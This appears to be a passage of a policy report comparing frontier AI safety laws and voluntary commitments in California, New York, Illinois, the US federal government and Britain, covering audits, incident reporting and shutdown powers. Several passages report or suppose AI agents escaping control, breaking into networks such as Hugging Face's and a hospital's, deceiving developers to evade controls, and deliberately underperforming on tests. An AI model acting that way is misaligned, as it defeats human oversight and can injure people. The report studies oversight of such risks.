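New York's regulator can add reporting duties by regulation, such as requiring more information after an incident or requiring companies to submit their frameworks. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power. But New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from RAISE, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

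California, New York and Illinois don't require their own governments to plan for an AI catastrophe. The Illinois emergency management agency only has to review incident reports and, from 2029, write an annual report for the governor and legislature.

### How the outside checks disappeared

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stronger, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and operators of computing clusters to identify their customers. It would also have put duties on auditors. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned a report from outside experts. Published in June 2025, it favored transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party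 evaluation.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 as a lighter replacement. According to CSIS, the first version did not require third-party checks. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it from the final text.

New York's legislators included third-party checks in the original RAISE bill but dropped them after strong opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. It largely follows California's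 law.

Both states retain only a disclosure requirement. A company must describe its approach to using third parties and tell the public how much they were involved with each model. A company that used no third parties can comply by saying so.

Illinois kept its mandatory audit by narrowing the requirement and delaying its start from 2027 to 2028. The X Radio, a local station, reported that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments specified who could conduct audits, what the audits should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also made clear that private citizens could not sue. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

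A pending Michigan bill would also require third-party checks, but CSIS judged it far from passage. A pending Massachusetts bill would leave them optional.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

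The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The state doesn't license auditors, so the developer initially decides whether an auditor is good enough, and it also chooses and pays the auditor. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues.

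Auditors get all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can forbid them to take notes or copies. The act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that some access is necessary to confirm a test result, but the developer could reply that records of the test are enough.

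In the report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. They can ask for access to the report itself, but the company may still keep its redactions, so the officials who enforce the law have no clear right under it to read the full report.

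METR considers this only an audit of procedure because the act does not direct the auditor to assess a model's safety. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help make pathogens, and to delay releasing any that scores above 60%. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, that the model scored 55%, that the right executives saw the result and that the public summary included it. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether 60% was a sensible limit, whether the questions were too easy, or whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

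The audit also covers only the section of the act on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would examine incident reporting only as far as the company's framework deals with incidents.

The procedural check still has some value. In California and New York, outsiders have little way of knowing whether a company follows its framework unless an employee speaks up. In Illinois, the auditor's list of deviations will go to the official who can sue over them.

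### California's auditor laws and the September order

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires an audit. Under one of them, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors, called independent verification organizations, that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. Technology trade associations opposed the bill.

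The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly allows developers not to hire one of these organizations. The incentive to hire one is legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

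AB 1405 sets compulsory rules for auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the legislature's official digest, describes a public registry where anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. A lawyers' guide on Mondaq adds that auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, may not review their own earlier work, and may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Illinois is the state that will require audits, but it has no equivalent registry.

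Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for SB 813's designation criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must also finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

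The order also called for expert recommendations on changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas under study, including placing a verification organization inside each frontier developer's labs and having outsiders verify safety frameworks. Some of the ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out. One was the emergency shutdown, or kill switch, which CSIS had described in its analysis through June as having lost support. The order followed the summer's escapes by AI agents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

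Newsom published the recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also limit recursive self-improvement. CalMatters reports that officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The experts recommend that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own. They also recommend cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours.

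As of December 6, 2026, these are only proposals. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, but Newsom's term is nearly over, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Preparations for audits seem likely to take place that year, but on the current timetable the first compulsory audit of a frontier developer in any of the three states won't begin until 2028.

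### One incident under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco company sells a frontier model in all three states. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an agent running on the model escapes the company's control, breaks into a Chicago hospital's network and shuts down an infusion pump, injuring a patient. At 9 a.m. on March 3, engineers find logs that support a reasonable belief that the model was involved. At 9 a.m. on March 5, they confirm that it was.

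Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury is a critical safety incident in all three states, but the clocks run differently:

| Law | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Facts that support a reasonable belief (March 3) | 9 a.m. on March 6 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same facts, or a determination that the incident occurred (March 5) | 9 a.m. on March 6, or March 8 on a reading more generous to the company |
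| California SB 53 | Discovery of the incident (March 3, or arguably March 5) | March 18, or arguably March 20 |

The Illinois act as signed gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, although CSIS lists it with California's 15 days. If the agent were still in the hospital's network and patients were in imminent danger, all three laws would require the company to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. Otherwise, officials in the company's home state could learn of the incident 12 days after those in Illinois. If the agent had escaped on December 1, 2026, only California's deadline would have applied.

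If the agent had broken into the same network and copied every patient's file without hurting anyone, the company would probably not have to report it in any of the three states. Without an injury, an incident must be reported only if it causes harm on the catastrophic scale or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose agent escaped during a cybersecurity exercise could dispute each of those points.

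The three laws have the same gap for model theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, none of them would require a report until someone died or was injured as a result. Signatories of the EU's Code would have to report the theft itself.

The year's most alarming incidents were break-ins with no reported injuries, so the state laws may not have required anyone to report them. Newsom singled out this gap in his order. The experts have recommended wider reporting, which would do more than a shorter deadline because a 48-hour limit has no effect on incidents that nobody has to report.

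### Across borders

SB 53 contains no clause limiting it to companies in California or models sold there. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", and Illinois's filing requirement has similar wording. A French or Chinese company that offered a large enough model to New Yorkers would have to comply. The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue and isn't limited to American sales, so a small lab inside a foreign conglomerate could qualify as a large developer.

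The states would have even more trouble than the EU enforcing their rules against such a company. A state attorney general would have to sue and persuade a court that it had jurisdiction. None of the laws requires a foreign developer to appoint a legal representative in the state or lets officials take a model off the market.

The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require must name a developer's main owners, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company in the large tier, so a developer that wanted to hide its owners might choose to pay the penalty.

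The states have even less power to share what they learn. If the hospital in the example had been in Sydney, California's Office of Emergency Services could have passed the company's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Illinois has a nearly identical list, and neither list mentions foreign authorities, so an official who sent the report to Australia would be acting without clear permission. The simplest lawful route would be to send it to the federal government, which could choose to pass it on.

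New York's regulator has discretion to send reports to "other governmental entities", and the act doesn't require those entities to be American. On a plain reading, it could share an incident report, or a summary of internal-use risks, with the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, and the provision is untested because the law isn't yet in force. It offers more scope for cross-border oversight than anything else in the three laws, but only for incidents that a company had to report.

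The 24-hour duty to warn may also cross borders. It requires disclosure to an authority "with jurisdiction" that suits the nature of the incident, but does not specify a country. If an AI agent threatened lives in Sydney, the natural authority to warn would be the Australian police.

The three states can let a company meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but not an EU one. California and New York can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole act if they include comparable independent audits. A company that has already sent the EU a full model report still has to satisfy each state separately. Congress could also override the state laws, as the White House has urged.

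The Illinois act does not require the auditor to be American, so a London firm with the right expertise might still be able to audit a San Francisco developer. The developer could cite US national security to limit what the firm took away. Such an audit would cross a border without involving a foreign government, and the British authorities would have no right to see the result.

SB 813 may go slightly further. It requires the state, as far as practicable, to let organizations reuse audits made for "substantially similar requirements", and it doesn't exclude foreign audits. An evaluation under the EU's Code could conceivably qualify. But California requires no audit, so reusing one would save a company some money without giving a foreign government any role.

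The proposed shutdown power would affect other countries differently. If California ordered a San Francisco company to switch off a model that runs on shared servers, users in Berlin and Tokyo could lose it too, even though their governments had no part in the decision.

### Trust and verification

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the most detailed defense of California's approach. Singer and colleagues argue that companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state should trust them to design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and have public bodies verify it. The evidence would later inform stricter rules. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois.

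Some of the contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law, though their arguments still have to be judged on their merits. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

The case for trust is reasonable, since detailed tests written into law in 2025 would probably have been out of date by the end of 2026. Hochul's complaint about vague duties is also partly fair, because a company can't comply with an undefined standard. These laws cost little for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

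SB 53 is much weaker on verification. It gives officials documents to read but does not itself give them the power to test a model, enter a lab or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first has to find out that it is false. The European Commission has more power over a model made in California than California does. Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

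They also expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities as recipients, so it would have to change for those governments to receive reports reliably.

It is too early to say how much evidence California's law has produced, because the state's first public report on critical safety incidents is not due until January 2027. The report will combine and anonymize the details. The law defines such incidents so narrowly that the report could be almost empty, even after a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke out of their test environments.

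## The United States federal government

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to write a safety framework, submit a model for testing or hire an auditor. The federal government relies instead on promises, which include testing agreements with five companies, a scheme for early government access to some models, and an accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Most frontier developers are American, so the federal government could compel more from them than any other authority. So far it has used that power to control who may use their models, by putting export controls on two Anthropic models and asking developers to withhold models from Britain.

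### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government's main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute. In its analysis through June 2026, CSIS listed CAISI agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, CAISI assesses a model's capabilities and their national security implications before its public release.

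A company without an agreement can legally release an untested model, and Meta was not on CSIS's list. The center also has no power to delay a release, whatever its tests show. Voluntary testing can still lead developers to fix problems, but only if they give enough access and care about the results.

### The June order and the National Security Agency

After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a stronger measure. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of an order that would allow models to be released only after they had "been proven safe". Trump then canceled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the draft, telling reporters he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China (Fortune, 2026).

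The order he signed on June 2 is voluntary. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The scheme works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
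2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
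4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the rejected draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes considerable new machinery despite the voluntary form.

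The order covers only cyber risks, because the NSA judges models by their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Classification keeps outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, and a foreign safety institute could not repeat the test without American permission. The NSA has the necessary expertise, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want a capable hacking model for its own use.

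On August 4, officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials did not publish the framework and that smaller developers objected.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The "super intelligence" accord of September 29, 2026 covers more risks. Trump prefers that term for AI and ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six companies whose leaders signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House has since listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

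The companies promised four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
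3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers escapes from test environments that may fall outside the EU's AI Act. It doesn't mention extinction, and it treats loss of control mainly as unwanted access to computer systems.

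The third layer is the weakest because the accord says so little about it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. The accord does leave these points undefined, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards. The Illinois act at least bars financial ties between the auditor and the company it audits.

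The accord also names no common auditor and no single way of testing, according to Business Standard. An "auditor or evaluator" could be an accountant reading approval records or a biologist testing whether a model will help with a dangerous experiment. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which carries legal risk. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

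A company that ignores a bad audit faces no penalty under the accord. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the four commitments do not include publishing them or sending them to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

### From promises to dates

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until about February 12, 2027 to finish its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

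The force also warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). For now the warning has little legal backing. Under the charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force will examine whether companies should have a legal duty to report such incidents.

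On December 3, the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
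| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois can require one, which is a point in favor of voluntary action. However, Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start without knowing what to measure the controls against.

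The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. Under the December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Read literally, that would go well beyond the Illinois audit of procedures, but the companies could equally treat the phrase as loose wording.

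Industry may write the missing standards. Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That organization could decide who is qualified to audit, though the companies being audited would probably have a large influence on the decision.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed attempt to make these duties binding is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, but it sorts developers by spending as well as revenue:

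| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

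A well-funded research company that falls below the states' revenue threshold would face the bill's heavier duties once its revenue passed $50 million over three years. A new office in the Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state does.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require companies to report more incidents, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. That would fill the largest gap in the state laws. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that an agent's brief escape during a test did not count.

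The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois but adds explicit access to staff and computer systems. Officials might still have trouble seeing the whole report, because one clause lets the company redact the copy it shows them on request, although another requires it to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

The licensed verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only in-house. It must also report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The Commerce Department could revoke its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite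 a test. Competition could also reward lenient verifiers, since developers choose which one to hire. The threat of losing a license is meant to discourage leniency, but revocation may come only after something has gone wrong.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is workable for a risk of 60 deaths. For extinction, a verifier would have to compare a very uncertain probability of human extinction with an equally uncertain forecast of medical and economic gains. A sufficiently optimistic forecast could justify a risk that most people would refuse.

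### Emergency shutdowns

The bill's strongest power is in section 8, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

If a verifier concluded on March 1 that a model could escape and attack the power grid, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary by March 4. A provisional order issued on March 5 would expire on April 19. If the secretary issued a final order on April 19, with a written finding, it would last until July 18, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

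An order under the bill could cover models that a company had never released, which the EU's powers may not cover. But the bill would also limit the government, because such an order would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

A separate bill, H.R. 9917, would require certain entities to keep the technical ability to shut down certain technology. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

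The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action. In late November, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, confirmed that none of the federal proposals on audits, testing or shutdown had become law. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take control of Congress (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*), so supporters would have to reintroduce the bills under different committee leaders.

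The bill does little for other countries. Incident reports would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who asked for them, but the bill does not list foreign authorities as recipients.

### Federal action against state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules, and states could still regulate how people use AI.

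The administration has been trying to remove state AI laws without putting much in their place. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that called for a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order depends on courts striking the laws down or states giving them up to keep federal funding.

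In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a plan to do so without creating a new regulatory body. The FRONTIER Act includes the override the White House requested but also creates an office that can license verifiers.

The December order has not stopped states from passing AI laws, and New York, Illinois and California have all done so since. The Justice Department set up an AI task force on January 9, 2026, almost certainly the one the order called for. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the department has since merged it into a larger body whose main targets are fraudsters, criminal organizations and foreign states that misuse AI. The new body took over the old one's staff and open matters, so it could still pursue cases against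 states.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel AI companies to answer questions without waiting for Congress to act. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

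The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which suits cases where a company's conduct doesn't match its claims. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The same reasoning might give the White House accord some legal force, since the FTC could check the claims of a company that advertised its compliance. A settlement could bind the company for years and require regular outside assessments.

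The FTC cannot use this power to license models or to require every developer to undergo testing before release. A company that truthfully disclosed a weak safety policy would be hard to accuse of deception. To call the policy unfair, the commission would have to show that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. This would be hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened, particularly one involving a model that no consumer has used.

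The probe may be more useful to foreign authorities than the rest of the federal regime is. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to share evidence with foreign law enforcement agencies investigating similar practices. The commission can choose whether to share, and it would provide investigation files, not access to a model.

### Planning for an emergency

The Super Intelligence Force's charter contains the closest public step toward a federal emergency plan for AI. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report on a copy that Politico obtained, says the force must identify measures to improve how the government and private sector prepare for and respond to threats. The force's remit covers energy, transport, agriculture, finance and emergency services, with particular attention to biological threats and the water supply.

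That instruction to recommend measures suggests that officials did not think existing plans were enough. The June order addresses a narrower part of the problem. It directs agencies to strengthen government networks, helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. These steps could reduce the damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack, but they don't establish who could order a data center offline if a model were spreading between networks.

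In *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) urge the force to prepare in case other safeguards fail. The force's charter gives it only 120 days, though the White House chief of staff can extend its work or hand it to another agency.

### The case for self-policing

The administration mainly argues that falling behind China would itself be dangerous. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), a sympathetic account from a conservative outlet, quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of what adversaries might do. He also said that leading would put the country in a better position to deal with AI's dangers. Trump has made the same case against slowing development.

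Critics reply that a promise won't restrain a company when it most wants to break it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the June order a step in the right direction but told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". He wants the government to be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Trahan objected that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

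The argument about China is strongest against long delays before release. It is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which need not delay a release and which the largest companies have already partly accepted. Clayton has also pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples of how to manage risk. Both can demand records from the firms they oversee and punish violations, which no federal body can yet do for AI safety.

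## Britain's AI Security Institute and the 2026 dispute over testing American models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release, but it relies on promises from AI companies, most of which are beyond Britain's legal reach. The US government also relies on promises from many of these companies, but Congress could turn those promises into law. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In September it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Britain announced in October that it had access to the latest models, but it still has no legal means of keeping that access.

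### What the institute does

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In 2025 a later government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, which suggested a turn toward crime and national defense. But Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament the same year that risks might also come "from the models themselves", so loss of control remained part of the institute's work.

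The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their cyber, chemical and biological abilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. They add that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

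Some developers give the institute much more access than an ordinary user gets. One of its tests simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the simulated network while running without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with an attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the institute spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

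A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Its exact budget is less clear. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a December 1, 2026 statement from the prime minister's office, announces another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't give the institute's share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute pays less than private companies but has still attracted strong technical staff.

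The institute's weakness is that developers set the terms of its access. A developer can decide which models the institute sees, when it sees them and how closely it can examine them. The institute can't delay a release, and a company that declines a test breaks no law. Depending on companies for access could also make the institute reluctant to embarrass them, though it has published unflattering findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

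### The frontier AI law that Britain promised

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under that approach, a medical regulator can examine an AI tool that a hospital wants to buy, but nobody is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before it is put to use.

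In a January 2026 parliamentary debate republished by Westminster Brief, one speaker criticized the government for failing to deliver the binding rules it had promised. In another debate on the site, from May, a minister offered only "ongoing conversations on further policy".

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules there were on reporting such incidents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The same day, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

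As of December 6, 2026, Britain has no frontier AI law, and no statute requires a frontier developer to write a safety framework, hire an auditor or submit a model for testing.

There is a reasonable case for waiting to legislate, because a weak law could give companies an excuse to offer only the minimum, and Britain already gets deeper access by asking than most governments do. But Parliament has more leverage than Britain's dependence on American companies suggests. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London, so British officials could enforce a legal duty against people and premises there.

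### What the cyber bill would add

The nearest thing to a frontier AI bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December. It would tighten cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centers and managed IT providers. Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

The bill's application to AI models is unclear. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes large language models and chatbots (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

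UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes government amendments that would give ministers power over the suppliers of important British organizations. If a supplier's product created a national security risk, a minister could order an essential service to restrict, remove or stop using it. The supplier could be a foreign company providing its service from abroad. Ministers could also require organizations to refer certain purchases to them for a decision.

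If ministers concluded that an American AI agent might damage the electricity network, they could order a grid operator to disconnect it within a set period and then send inspectors to check. The order and the inspection would apply to the British operator, so the American developer would lose a customer but wouldn't have to show anyone the model.

Lord Clement-Jones has proposed a clause entitled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". It would make the institute, now a research body, more like a regulator, though its inspection powers would not extend beyond Britain.

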